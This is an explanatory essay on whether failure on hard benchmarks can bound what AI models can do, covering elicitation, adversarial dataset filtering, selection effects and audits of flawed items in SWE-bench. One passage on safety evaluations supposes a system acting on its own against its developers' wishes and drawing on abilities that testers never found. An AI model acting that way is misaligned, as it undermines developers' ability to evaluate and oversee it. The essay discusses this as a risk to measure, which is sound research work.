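# Can failure on hard benchmarks bound what an AI model can do?

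## What does it mean to bound what a model can do?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for marking the answers, that testers can give to any AI model. The score is usually the share of items the model gets right. Most of the models at issue are large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text and respond to the text a user supplies (the prompt). Researchers use benchmarks to compare models and track progress. As models improve, easy benchmarks stop being useful, so the builders of new ones look for hard items, often by keeping the questions that leading models got wrong. Scores on these hard benchmarks start low, sometimes close to zero, and people interpret them as limits on what AI can do. Whether that interpretation is correct depends first on what "cannot do" means.

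Every test of a model depends on choices by the testers, who write the prompt, set the number of attempts and the length of the answer, and decide whether the model may search the web or run code. For longer tasks, they also wrap the model in software called a harness, which supplies tools and memory, carries out the actions the model requests, and returns the results. Testing an "agent" always means testing the harness and model together, according to the definitions in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

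Elicitation means getting a model's best performance out of it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as "unlocking or enhancing a model's abilities after it has been trained", in order to measure them. The paper is official guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union. It adds that a model's performance with a poorly suited prompt is poor evidence of what it could do with a better one. A capability is therefore what a model can reliably do under stated conditions, rather than what it did on one test.

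### Why success and failure are not symmetrical

If a model solves a problem once, it can solve that problem under at least the conditions of that attempt, and later failures don't change this. A failure shows only that one attempt, under one set of conditions, did not work. The model might still succeed with a different prompt or harness, or on another attempt.

A little notation makes the point exact. Write *s*(*c*) for the model's success rate under conditions *c*, and *s\** for the highest value that *s*(*c*) reaches over all the conditions anyone could feasibly arrange. Every test happens under some particular conditions *c*₀, and *s*(*c*₀) ≤ *s\** by definition. So a measured score, sampling error aside, is a lower bound on *s\**: the model can do at least this well. An upper bound, a claim that it can do no better than some level, has to cover all the conditions that nobody tried.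 (The Network's guidance also speaks of measuring "the upper bound of a model's capability", but means the best performance that evaluators can get. In the stricter sense, a search of that kind yields a lower bound, because somebody else may search better.)

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capabilities but not upper bounds. Their main example is a benchmark of software vulnerabilities. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old, at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. With a new harness from a project named Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly. The 5% should be compared with the 71%, since extra attempts would raise almost any score, and the 71% is enough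 to refute a claim that the model could not do such work.

The lower bound is less certain than it looks, though. A blind guess on a four-option multiple-choice item is right a quarter of the time. A model may also have seen the answer in its training text, or it may rely on a shortcut. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, a critical essay on such claims, describes a system that classified skin cancers correctly from photographs partly by picking up on rulers, which appeared less often beside harmless growths. A success shows that the model can produce the right answer under those conditions, but showing that it can do the kind of task the item represents takes further argument.

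### Four claims in one sentence

Suppose a model scores 0 on 50 math contest problems, with one attempt at each, a plain prompt and no tools. "The model cannot do these problems" could mean any of four claims, which differ greatly in strength.

The weakest claim is only about what happened in that run, in which the model solved none of the problems. Outputs vary from one attempt to the next, and a model with a 2% chance of solving each problem would score 0 in more than a third of such runs. Ten more runs would very probably produce some solutions.

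A stronger claim is that the model, given that prompt and no tools, solves few or no problems of this sort. Statistics can put an upper bound on that rate. Suppose the 50 problems are a random draw from a large pool, and the model, set up this way, would solve a share *p* of the pool at the first attempt. The chance that it solves none of the 50 is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰, which drops below 5% once *p* passes about 6%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 6%. Barnett and Thiergart accept this sort of inference from tested questions to others in the same set, so their denial of upper bounds must be about a broader claim. But the 6% bound holds only for the pool the problems came from, and it assumes that the answers were marked correctly. When a leading model fails a task on every one of many attempts, Anthropic's engineers usually take it as a sign that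 the task is broken.

A claim about this model under any feasible elicitation is stronger still. The 50 zeros would have to be evidence that the model would also fail with longer answers, better prompts, a harness that can run code and perhaps some further training. The run's statistics can't support that inference, because the tester sampled problems but not conditions. Testing a thousand problems under the same poor prompt would tighten the estimate of *s*(*c*₀) but not of *s\**.

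What counts as "feasible" also depends on who is using the model's abilities. Barnett and Thiergart point out that if the worry is people misusing a model, evaluators need only consider what people could get out of it. If the worry is a system that acts on its own against its developers' wishes, it might use abilities that no human tester had found. A score of zero could therefore be good enough evidence about misuse but useless for judging the risk from a system acting on its own.

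The strongest claim is that language models in general cannot do contest mathematics. Scores of zero from ten other models would not establish this, because all ten might share a training gap that the next developer fills. Anyone making this claim needs to explain why the failure follows from something all language models share, such as their architecture or the way they learn.

People slide between these claims easily, because the sentence stays the same while its scope grows.

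### Performance and competence

Psychologists who study infants and animals have long had to interpret failures by subjects who cannot report what they know. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) applies one of the distinctions they use, between competence and performance, to machines. Competence is a system's underlying knowledge, "the internal rules and states that ultimately explain a given capacity". Performance is how the system behaves when something prompts it to express that knowledge. The distinction comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate the verb, and a listener who fails to follow a convoluted sentence may be limited by memory rather than by knowledge of grammar.

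On this account, a failure may show that an ability is missing, or only that something else prevented its use. Babies drop their favourite toys with no apparent concern for gravity, but this could reflect poor motor control rather than ignorance of gravity. When psychologists used puppet shows instead of toys, infants stared longer at objects that floated without support, as if surprised. Chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for English, so researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax, and because signing doesn't depend on the vocal tract, his failure was some evidence that he lacked the ability.

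So for Firestone, a failure is evidence of missing competence to the extent that the testers have dealt with constraints that would have caused it even in a competent system. Competence can't be observed directly, so a defender of any system can always imagine one more constraint that hid it, and if imagining one were enough, no failure would ever count. To prevent this abuse of the distinction, Firestone wants researchers to name the constraint, then remove it or argue that it makes no difference, and see whether the failure persists.

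Firestone thinks at least one machine failure cannot be explained by an unfair comparison, and it concerns a whole kind of model. In an experiment he recounts, Kim and colleagues trained nine convolutional networks (a type of image-recognition system) on simple visual puzzles. The networks readily learned to tell whether two objects touched, but all nine stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. People needed six examples to learn one such same-or-different puzzle, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Firestone argues that blurred vision could not explain the gap, that people and networks had the same two answers to choose from, and that the images did not evidently favour humans (ducklings and pigeons manage similar tasks). He concludes that the difference is deep.

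That claim is about as well supported as behavioural evidence allows for a kind of model, but it is still narrower than "cannot". The experimenters wrote of an inability to learn such relations "efficiently and robustly", and Firestone mentions in a footnote an inefficient, brute-force way around the problem. He also allows that some other test might reveal the ability.

His subject is whether image classifiers resemble human minds, so his distinction does not automatically apply to limits on language models, but others have applied it there. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, a later set of recommendations for testing, cites Firestone's distinction alongside work by Hu and Frank, who argue that the side demands of a task can mask what a model can do. In the contest example, a strict answer format might be such a demand, because a model could get the mathematics right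 and still score zero.

### Capability as success when the model "tries"

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, start from the philosophy of human abilities. The crude form of their proposal is that a model has a capability to do something just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried" (their quotation marks). The account does not depend on models having intentions. An output counts as an attempt at a task when the best explanation of it is that it is directed at that task.

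They offer a behavioural check for this. The output should change when a tester changes the input in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same when the change does not matter. If a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?", replacing 23 with 24 should alter the answer, but asking for "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. A model instructed to output 57 for every input would give the right answer but fail the check, so its success is no evidence that it can add. The check thus excludes coincidental successes, and failures can be sorted in a similar way.

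Under the full definition, roughly, a model is able to do a task if its attempts succeed reliably over many questions under at least one set of background conditions (prompt, method of sampling outputs and so on). To apply the definition, testers put many questions to the model under several sets of conditions, discard every output that was not an attempt, and measure the success rate among the rest. A refusal is therefore not evidence of inability, and a failed attempt is evidence against success only under the conditions tested. By this definition, one set of conditions that works is enough to show that a model is able, but a verdict of "not able" requires that no set works, and testers can only ever run some of them.

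Suppose that 30 of the model's outputs on the 50 problems were refusals, or stock guesses that stayed the same when a tester changed the numbers in the problem. That leaves 20 real attempts, all of which failed. The headline score is still 0, but the 95% ceiling on the success rate of attempts rises from about 6% to about 14%.

The account is hard to apply to a model trained so thoroughly that it never attempts some harmful task, whatever the prompt. The model seems to have lost the ability, yet "it would succeed if it tried" might still be true. Harding and Sharadin recognize this problem and point to a possible amendment, under which a model can do a task if some action, not necessarily the task itself, is practically available to it, and if by trying that action it would typically do the task. For them, how available an action is to a language model depends on how likely the model is to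 produce text that carries it out. They also count a model after further training as a new model, though if very little training brings out a skill, they take this as indirect evidence that the old model had it. The official definition of elicitation, which includes the word "enhancing", does not separate the model before further training from the model after it. Two evaluators could therefore agree on every result and still disagree about whether "this model" can do the task.

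### Who wants an upper bound

Developers of the most advanced models try to bound what a model can do because their safety frameworks tie precautions to dangerous capabilities. They take a model's failure on tests as evidence that it lacks those capabilities. Barnett and Thiergart trace this reasoning to the premise that a model probably cannot cause harm with a capability it does not show in evaluations. For misuse, that premise has to hold under every condition an attacker could arrange.

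Forecasters and governments want to know how close models are to some threshold. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) built a mathematical model of testing for dangerous capabilities. They place danger on a single scale (a large simplification) and assume that a system always fails tests for levels above its true one. Evaluators report the highest level at which any test succeeded, so the report can be too low but never too high. The size of the shortfall depends on the tests' sensitivity, a rate *r* at which they detect abilities the system has. If *r* is the same all along the scale, the chance that the report falls short of the truth by *d* or more is e^(−*rd*). The chance of a shortfall of at least one unit is therefore 5% when *r* is 3 and 61% when *r* is 0.5.

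The formula from Bova and his co-authors can also give an upper bound. Someone who knew *r* could add a margin *d* to the reported level to get a ceiling with confidence 1 − e^(−*rd*). A failed test therefore limits a capability to the extent that someone knows how often the test would have detected it, and they warn that an accurate figure will usually be hard to get.

Critics of claims about AI want ceilings for another purpose. High scores may come from memorised answers or shortcuts, so failures can look like more trustworthy evidence. Firestone quotes researchers who saw "an astonishing difference in the information processing of humans and machines" in the errors that image classifiers make on very slightly altered pictures. He replies that human eyes, and sometimes the screens, lose the alteration before the mind can process it. The critics are right to be cautious about success, but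 the same caution applies to failure, because a model may score zero for reasons other than a lack of ability.

All of these people need a claim about every feasible way of eliciting a model's abilities, or about a whole kind of model, but a score of 0 out of 50 by itself supports only a claim about the model as tested. Whether it supports a broader claim depends on the problems, the test conditions and the models.

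## How are hard test sets built, and how does the selection shape the score?

When builders fill a hard benchmark with questions that existing models (the screening models) got wrong, that selection causes some of the low score that follows. The size of the effect depends on the procedure. Filtering an old dataset produces a quite different set of questions from asking people to write questions that beat a model, or having mathematicians grade questions by hand.

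### Filtering an old dataset

AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, is the best-known algorithm for making an existing dataset harder. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced it to build a set of commonsense puzzles. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues then developed a theory of it and tested it on more datasets in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020).

They were targeting shortcuts. One of their datasets, SNLI, pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the test-taker has to say whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves the matter open. Guessing gets about a third right. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, was trained on the hypotheses alone and got 72% right without seeing any premises. The wording of the hypotheses evidently gave many answers away.

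On SNLI, the procedure works like this:

1. The researchers train RoBERTa on a random tenth of the training items and put that tenth aside. The trained model converts every other item into a list of numbers, its internal representation of the text.
2. The algorithm picks 50,000 of these items at random, fits a simple linear classifier to their numbers and answers, and uses the classifier to predict the answers to all the rest.
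3. It does this 64 times with new random splits. Each item's predictability score is the number of correct predictions of its answer, divided by the number of all predictions of it.
4. It deletes the items with the highest scores, at most 10,000 in a round, and only those that score 0.75 or more.
5. It starts again from the random splits with whatever is left, and stops after a round in which fewer than 10,000 items reach 0.75.

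The algorithm removes an item because a simple classifier can get its answer from RoBERTa's representation, using patterns found in other items. This can happen when the item contains a shortcut or when it is simply easy, and Le Bras and colleagues concede that the algorithm may delete some easy items.

The filter cut the training set from 550,000 items to 92,000. When RoBERTa was retrained and tested on the remaining items, its accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. Cutting the training set to the same size at random lowered accuracy only to 88.3%, so the loss of training data explains little of the drop. The version given only the hypotheses fell to 48.5%, which suggests that the filter had removed many of the shortcuts. When the filter used a representation from an older, weaker model, RoBERTa's accuracy fell only to 78.9%.

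A filter of this kind can remove only the shortcuts that its screening model finds. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) examines multiple-choice law questions, including a set filtered until one model could no longer find the answers from the options alone. GPT-5.6, a recent OpenAI model, still answered about half of that set correctly without seeing the questions.

### Writing questions until a model fails

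Another approach is to have people write new questions designed to make a model fail. For *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) hired online workers to do this for the same kind of task as SNLI, and named the dataset ANLI. Each worker saw a short passage and a target label, and tried to write a hypothesis that fitted the label but that the model would misjudge. The worker saw the model's answer at once and could try again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 times in later ones. When the model was wrong, two other people checked the label, and a third broke any tie. There were three rounds, each against a model trained on more data than the last. The test sets contain only examples that the model got wrong and whose labels the checkers confirmed.

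In the first round, people tried to fool BERT, a language model from 2018. BERT misjudged about 30% of the hypotheses they submitted, and checkers confirmed real errors on 18% of all submissions. BERT scores 0.0% on the test set made from those errors, which Nie and colleagues say is by design. It would have scored zero even if it had failed on only 2% of the hypotheses. The 18% is more informative because it is a failure rate over a known, though odd, group of examples, and Nie and colleagues recommend using this rate to judge models.

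For the later rounds, the researchers used several copies of RoBERTa that differed only in their random seed (the arbitrary starting point for training), and picked one at random for each attempt. The confirmed error rate fell to between 8% and 9%. RoBERTa scored 19.3% and 20.4% on the test sets from those rounds, well below the 33% expected from guessing. The scores are above zero because one copy could succeed where another had failed.

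Nie and colleagues conclude that the workers had found weaknesses of a whole class of models. Consistent with this, BERT got only about 29% on each of the two later rounds, although nobody had written those questions against it. Other results narrow this conclusion. Without any training on ANLI, RoBERTa got 47.6% on the round written against BERT. BERT itself got 57% on that round after training on data from all three rounds. So the score of zero applies to one trained copy of BERT, and another copy with the same architecture could do much better.

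### Rejecting what leading models can answer

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) applies a similar screen to questions from academics. Nearly 1,000 people wrote questions for it, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees, and a $500,000 prize fund encouraged them (Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors, 2026, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*).

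Before accepting a question, the submission system tested it on leading models. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 tried every question, and o1-mini and o1-preview tried those without images. The system accepted a question with a short exact answer only if every model that tried it got it wrong, but it let one model get a multiple-choice question right, to allow for a lucky guess. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that met these conditions. Human reviewers reduced these to about 6,000 candidates, and the public set contains 2,500.

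The screening models then scored between 2.7% (GPT-4o) and 8.0% (o1) on the finished set. The organisers attribute the low scores partly to the design. Roughly four in five attempts didn't lead to a question that beat the models, and the published scores leave those attempts out. That proportion matters more than the scores to someone who wants to know how often these models can answer questions that experts think worth asking.

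### Hard subsets, harder successors and expert grading

Builders can also select whole tasks. BIG-Bench Hard consists of 23 of the more challenging tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. By 2025 the best models scored over 90% on it. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) point out in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* that some of these 23 tasks also had shortcuts. In one task about naming shapes from drawing commands, three "line" commands always meant a triangle.

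BIG-Bench Extra Hard replaced each of the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard with a harder one that tests a similar skill. The researchers used two of Google's Gemini models as references and revised each task until both scored below 70% on it. Sometimes they had to examine how a model was solving a task. They first lengthened the expressions in a logic task, such as "(not True) or False", but accuracy stayed high because the reference model wrote the problem as a line of Python code. So they replaced some of the "True" and "False" terms with sentences such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa", which code alone can't evaluate. They acknowledge that this process biases the benchmark towards certain kinds of failure. If their reference model had not used code, they might have stopped earlier and left a task that was too easy for models that did.

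Kazemi and colleagues score each model on the new benchmark by the harmonic mean of its task scores, which a few very low scores pull down sharply. On this measure, the best general-purpose model scored 9.8% and the best reasoning model 44.8%. When every question counts equally, the best scores in these two groups are 23.9% and 54.2%. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, got more than 75% on three tasks but almost nothing on several others, so its overall score was 6.8%. The harmonic mean is defensible because the researchers wanted to reward models that reason well across all tasks, but anyone who reads the 9.8% as the share of questions answered correctly will underestimate that share by more than half.

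FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI maintains, relies on expert judgement. Mathematicians write the problems, and the builders sort them into tiers of difficulty, with research-level problems in Tier 4. To the extent that people's judgement decides a problem's tier, a model's luck on a particular run cannot affect it. However, the problems that people judge to be hard may not be hard for models.

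### How much of the failure was luck?

A model's answers vary between attempts, so it may fail an item in the screening run and pass it in the next. Suppose a builder starts with 10,000 items. The model succeeds 98% of the time on 8,000 of them and 60% of the time on the other 2,000, or about 90% overall. In a single run it will fail about 160 of the easier items and 800 of the harder ones. The builder keeps these 960 and discards the rest.

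The model scores zero on the selected items in the run that was used to select them. If we run the same model again with nothing changed, it should get about 157 of the 160 right and 480 of the 800, or 66% of the set. If the second run were reported as a new model's, the rise from 0% to 66% would look like remarkable progress.

The set is harder than the original pool, since 66% is well below 90%. It is just nowhere near as hard as the zero suggests. Write *m* for the model's average success rate over the whole pool, and *V* for the variance of its success rate from item to item. If the builder keeps the items that the model failed in one run, its expected score on a fresh run is

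*m* − *V* / (1 − *m*).

In the example, *m* is 0.904 and *V* is about 0.023, which gives a fresh score of 0.66. If every item were equally hard for the model, *V* would be zero and the fresh score would return to 90%, because the failures would have been due to chance alone. If the model were certain either to pass or to fail each item, *V* would equal *m*(1 − *m*) and the fresh score would be zero.

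Builders can reduce the role of luck by keeping only items that the model fails repeatedly. If the pool also contains 100 items that the model can never solve, they make up 100 of the 1,060 failures after one screening run, and the model still scores 60% on those 1,060 items in a fresh run. When the builder keeps only the items that the model fails eight times in a row, all 100 impossible items remain, along with one or two others, and the fresh score drops below 1%. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark for checking medical reasoning, used eight attempts in this way as one of its filters.

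How closely a real test resembles the example depends on how many of its items a model passes only some of the time. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) drew 30 items from each of several benchmarks, gave each item to three models ten times, and counted the items that at least one model answered correctly between one and nine times. Of the 30 items, the count was 21 for the hard part of Omni-MATH (olympiad-level mathematics problems), 8 for GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), and 2 for MMLU-Pro (a broad test of knowledge). These samples are small, but they suggest that inconsistent success is common on some hard sets and fairly rare on other tests.

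Luck seems to account for only a few points on HLE. Its organisers attribute the screening models' scores above zero to inconsistency in the models' answers, and the highest of those scores is 8%. Even that may overstate the effect, because the multiple-choice rule let in questions that one model had answered correctly. Most of the failures in the screening were therefore ones that the same models would repeat under similar conditions. The low score for o1 is good evidence about those 2,500 questions with that sort of prompt, but much weaker evidence about expert questions in general, because the screen had removed so many that models could answer.

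The same problem arises at the top of a ranking, where the leading model probably owes its place partly to luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) tests a correction for this by splitting each benchmark's tasks in half, ranking the models on one half and scoring the winners on the other. The equivalent for a hard set is to choose the items using one run of the screening model and report its score from another. A second run would not have helped with BERT, which gives the same answer every time. The comparable check for BERT is to retrain it with a different seed, and RoBERTa's scores of about 20% give some idea of what that might show.

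### What happens to the ranking of models?

Even after accounting for luck, the choice of screening model matters. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest test of this for AFLite, using 18 models. The biggest was a tiny fraction of the size of today's leading systems, but the study's design is still instructive.

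The researchers used each of the 18 models in turn as the screening model, then evaluated all 18 on each resulting test. They did this on four datasets: SNLI, MNLI (a more varied relative of SNLI), and two sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. They filtered only the test items and trained the evaluated models on the full training data. Le Bras and colleagues had filtered both the test items and the training data, so the drop in accuracy they measured combined the effects of a harder test and different training.

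Stronger screening models produced harder tests. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the unfiltered MNLI items. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, where guessing would score about 33%. Most models still scored far above chance on the two multiple-choice sets.

The ranking of the models changed with the screening model, and on SNLI and MNLI the strongest filters distorted it badly. This was true even when Phang and colleagues ignored cases where a model was tested on a set it had helped to filter. One possible reason is noise. On MNLI, the models scored between about 35% and 45% under the strongest filters, with an average gap of about 0.6 points between neighbours in the ranking. On a test of 1,000 items, a score near 40% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so neighbours would often swap places by chance. Phang and colleagues accept that some instability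 like this is expected once most of the remaining items are hard for every model.

Models built from the same pretrained model as the filter (the version before training on a particular task) nearly always fell several places in the ranking, except for the weakest, which were already at the bottom. None rose, and noise does not explain this pattern. There were similar signs in ANLI, where RoBERTa scored markedly below chance on the rounds written against it, while most other models scored near chance. Phang and colleagues advise researchers not to measure the difficulty of a filtered set with the model that filtered it.

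More recent evidence on this penalty is thin. *Gated Against One Model* reports that its filtered legal questions seem to lower other models' scores more when those models' guesses, made without seeing the question, match the screening model's. That pattern depends on one of only twelve data points, and the paper offers it only as a hypothesis to test. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, compares 15 models from the five families used for its filtering with three from other families. The researchers attribute the large gap between the groups to the strength of the Claude and GPT models in the first. Because the groups differ so much in ability, a moderate effect of the filtering in either direction would be hard to detect.

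Phang and colleagues also examined how much human labellers agreed on the items left in the filtered sets. Five people had labelled each test item in SNLI and MNLI, and at least three had to agree. Agreement was high on the items that AFLite deleted in its first pass and lower on those that survived. The stronger the screening model, the lower the agreement on the surviving items. When labellers split three to two, one of the five picked at random would match the official answer 60% of the time, so a model that scores 60% on such items is doing about as well as a person. Some of these items may be difficult, some ambiguous and some mislabelled, but the researchers could not determine the proportions. They think disputed items can still be useful if the scoring accounts for the distribution of people's answers.

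A later version of the study, a workshop abstract by Phang, Chen and colleagues (2022), adds a method that slightly rewords items. Its overall conclusions about difficulty and unstable rankings are the same.

A test can be made harder without changing the ranking of models much. *MMGist* (2026) reduces a pool of 23,250 questions about images to 7,262, largely by removing items that models can answer without looking properly at the image and items that nearly all models get right. The average score of 27 models fell by 20.3 points, but the rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.98. The gap between the top five and the bottom five widened from 26.9 points to 32.3. *Benchmark^2* (2026) keeps about 35% of the items in existing benchmarks, chosen because they separate strong models from weak ones, and preserves the ranking almost as well, with a correlation of 0.93.

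Neither of these repeats Phang and colleagues' experiment with current models. Both selected items by rules other than failure by one strong model. Most likely, rankings become less reliable when a filter leaves mostly items on which models are close to guessing or people disagree, and stay reliable when the remaining items still separate stronger models from weaker ones.

A set chosen partly by one model's failures may be only slightly harder for other models. *MedPRMBench* has a hard subset of 700 samples, each based on a question that GPT-4o-mini failed in all eight attempts. Nine leading models scored on average 1.5 points lower on this subset than on the full benchmark. The comparison is loose, because the samples also had to meet three other criteria and the nine models had to find errors in worked reasoning rather than answer the questions. Still, *MedPRMBench* calls the subset a "model-dependent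 stress test".

### Could people score zero too?

Bowman, who co-wrote the 18-model study, went further than that paper in his slides for a talk, *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*. He accepts that questions written against a model are promising as training data and for analysing the model's behaviour, but he calls the method "unfixably broken" as a way of making test sets.

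Bowman points out that a system scores zero on a test set made up entirely of its failures, even if it makes only a few errors or debatable judgements and is otherwise very good. People make errors and debatable judgements too, so a patient collector could build a set of language questions on which people score 0%, and nobody would conclude that people can't understand language. Since the method can give that result for people, Bowman argues, its absolute scores mean nothing for models either.

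AFLite filtered SNLI by removing items that were easy to predict from RoBERTa's representation. RoBERTa outscored people on the original set, 92.6% to 88.1%, but people outscored RoBERTa on the filtered version, 77.8% to 62.6%. No similar filter removed the items that were easy for people, so a lead for people on such a set can't be taken at face value.

Debatable items add to the effect. When people could reasonably give an item either of two labels, it enters the test set only if the model picks the label the writer didn't have in mind and the checkers side with the writer. The answer key therefore disagrees with the model's answer on every debatable item in the finished set. Bowman warns that common interfaces for this kind of work make it easy to introduce such a skew by accident.

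Builders of hard test sets can reply that they need harder tests because one on which every leading model scores over 90% can hardly rank those models. They can also reply that the zero score Bowman describes applies only to the model used for screening. A model that took no part in the screening could in principle answer every question correctly, so its score is not fixed in advance.

A hard test does leave room for scores to differ. On HLE, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and the later GPT-5 scored 25.3%, a difference that a saturated test would have hidden. But a low average doesn't help distinguish models if their scores are close together, as they were on the filtered MNLI. HLE's organisers also caution that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

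The point about outsiders is harder to rely on, partly because there are few real outsiders. HLE's organisers list three models released after the benchmark, and all three come from companies whose earlier models did the screening. Phang and colleagues measured the penalty only for models with the same pretrained base, so their results don't show whether it carries over to a company's next generation. DeepSeek R1, which was not used for screening, scored 8.5% on the text-only questions, while o1, which was, scored 8.0% on the full set. This comparison gives no sign that the screening put o1 at a great disadvantage.

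*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* is similarly reassuring. Its reference reasoning model scored 20.2%, far above DeepSeek R1 and well below the best performer, OpenAI's o3-mini. Its selection rule was milder, since a task only had to keep the reference models below 70%. Even so, Kazemi and colleagues say it may not be possible to compare the reference models fairly with others until newer versions of the reference models arrive.

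So the reply supports some comparisons between models, but it doesn't make the absolute score meaningful. An outside model's 25% is its success rate on questions that other models failed. To convert that into a success rate on expert questions, we would need to know how the same model does on the questions the screen rejected, and what share of the whole those were. Bowman recommends avoiding the problem by deciding what skills and subjects a test should cover, hiring careful people to collect a representative sample, and checking the items thoroughly, even if the set ends up smaller. He also suggests using people without the relevant expertise as the opponent, so that no model's errors determine what goes into the test.

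He also worries about people quoting these scores as measures of absolute ability, which he calls underclaiming. Operators who see a system working well may stop trusting researchers who say it can't work well, and then ignore their other warnings. Researchers who believe the low scores may start working too late on the problems that very capable systems would bring.

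## How many of the failed items can be solved at all?

Choosing items because models fail them also brings in broken items that nobody could pass. Some have a wrong answer in the key, and others leave out information needed to solve them. Some programming tasks have automatic tests that reject working solutions. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 study of reasoning models, included some puzzles that had no solution. Even a very able model will nearly always fail a broken item, so interpreting a low score as a limit on what a model can do requires knowing how many of the failures came from broken items.

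### Why broken items gather among the failures

Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 items (5%) are broken. A model passes one of the broken items, perhaps by guessing, and fails the other 49. If it passes 90% of the 950 sound items, it fails 95 of those, so broken items make up 49 of its 144 failures, or about a third. A better model that passes 98% of the sound items fails only 19 of them but still fails the same 49 broken ones, which make up 72% of its 68 failures.

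| Pass rate on sound items | Sound items failed | Broken items failed | Broken share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 49 | 9% |
| 90% | 95 | 49 | 34% |
| 98% | 19 | 49 | 72% |
| 99.5% | about 5 | 49 | 91% |

In general, if a share *b* of the items is broken, and the model passes a share *q* of the broken items and *p* of the sound ones, the broken share of its failures is

*b*(1 − *q*) / [*b*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *p*)].

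As *p* approaches 1, this share also approaches 1, even if *b* is tiny. So the stronger a model is, the less we can learn about it from its remaining failures.

The same arithmetic applies to building a hard set. Keeping only the items that the 98% model failed gives a set of 68, of which 49 are broken. A solver who never fails a sound item would score about 29% on it. Keeping only the items that are failed repeatedly removes failures due to bad luck, but the share of broken items rises as sound ones drop out.

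### What the audits found

The 5% in this example is invented. For several well-known benchmarks, auditors have gone back to the items and counted.

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software. The model gets a bug report and the code from before the repair, and its fix must pass hidden tests that came with the original human fix. Some of the problems were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers per problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

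By early 2026, the best score on those 500 problems had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the problems. The auditors took the 138 problems that o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. The auditors concluded that 59.4% of the 138 had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible for any model or person to solve.

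The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the 138 problems, was tests that accepted only one way of writing the fix. In one problem, the task is to make a diagram tool take account of Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task description, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behavior that was not requested in the task description. The human fix for one of these problems repaired three faults in a mathematical function, but the task description mentions only one. Models often fixed that fault and then failed the tests for the other two.

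About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed, and all of them had passed the earlier review by three engineers. A model that solved every other problem would score 83.6%, 2.7 points above the 80.9% the best model had reached, so the flawed problems account for most of the apparent room for improvement.

That ceiling is only approximate, though. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter that the report doesn't call for, and the model's written reasoning included the software version that introduced it. A pass on a broken item is therefore more likely to reflect memorised material than skill. The audit also covered only problems that o3 often failed, so nobody knows how many flaws the engineers would have found in problems that o3 solved every time.

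OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. An automated filter read the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as suspect, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents with access to the code ran tests and examined failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. That review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, which is between the two results.

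Models can pass some of the tasks that the auditors called broken. The best model passed 80.3% of the 731 tasks, about 587, but only 531 were sound by the lower of the two counts, so it must have passed at least 56 of the broken ones. Some of those have overly lenient tests that accept incomplete fixes, which raises scores. But the agents put only about 30 tasks in that category, so the model must also have passed some tasks with unfair tests or missing instructions, by guessing or from memory.

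The 30% is OpenAI's own estimate and has not been independently checked. OpenAI has some interest in finding the test at fault, because it sells models that are tested on these benchmarks. Others also had doubts. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its index of coding agents in mid-June.

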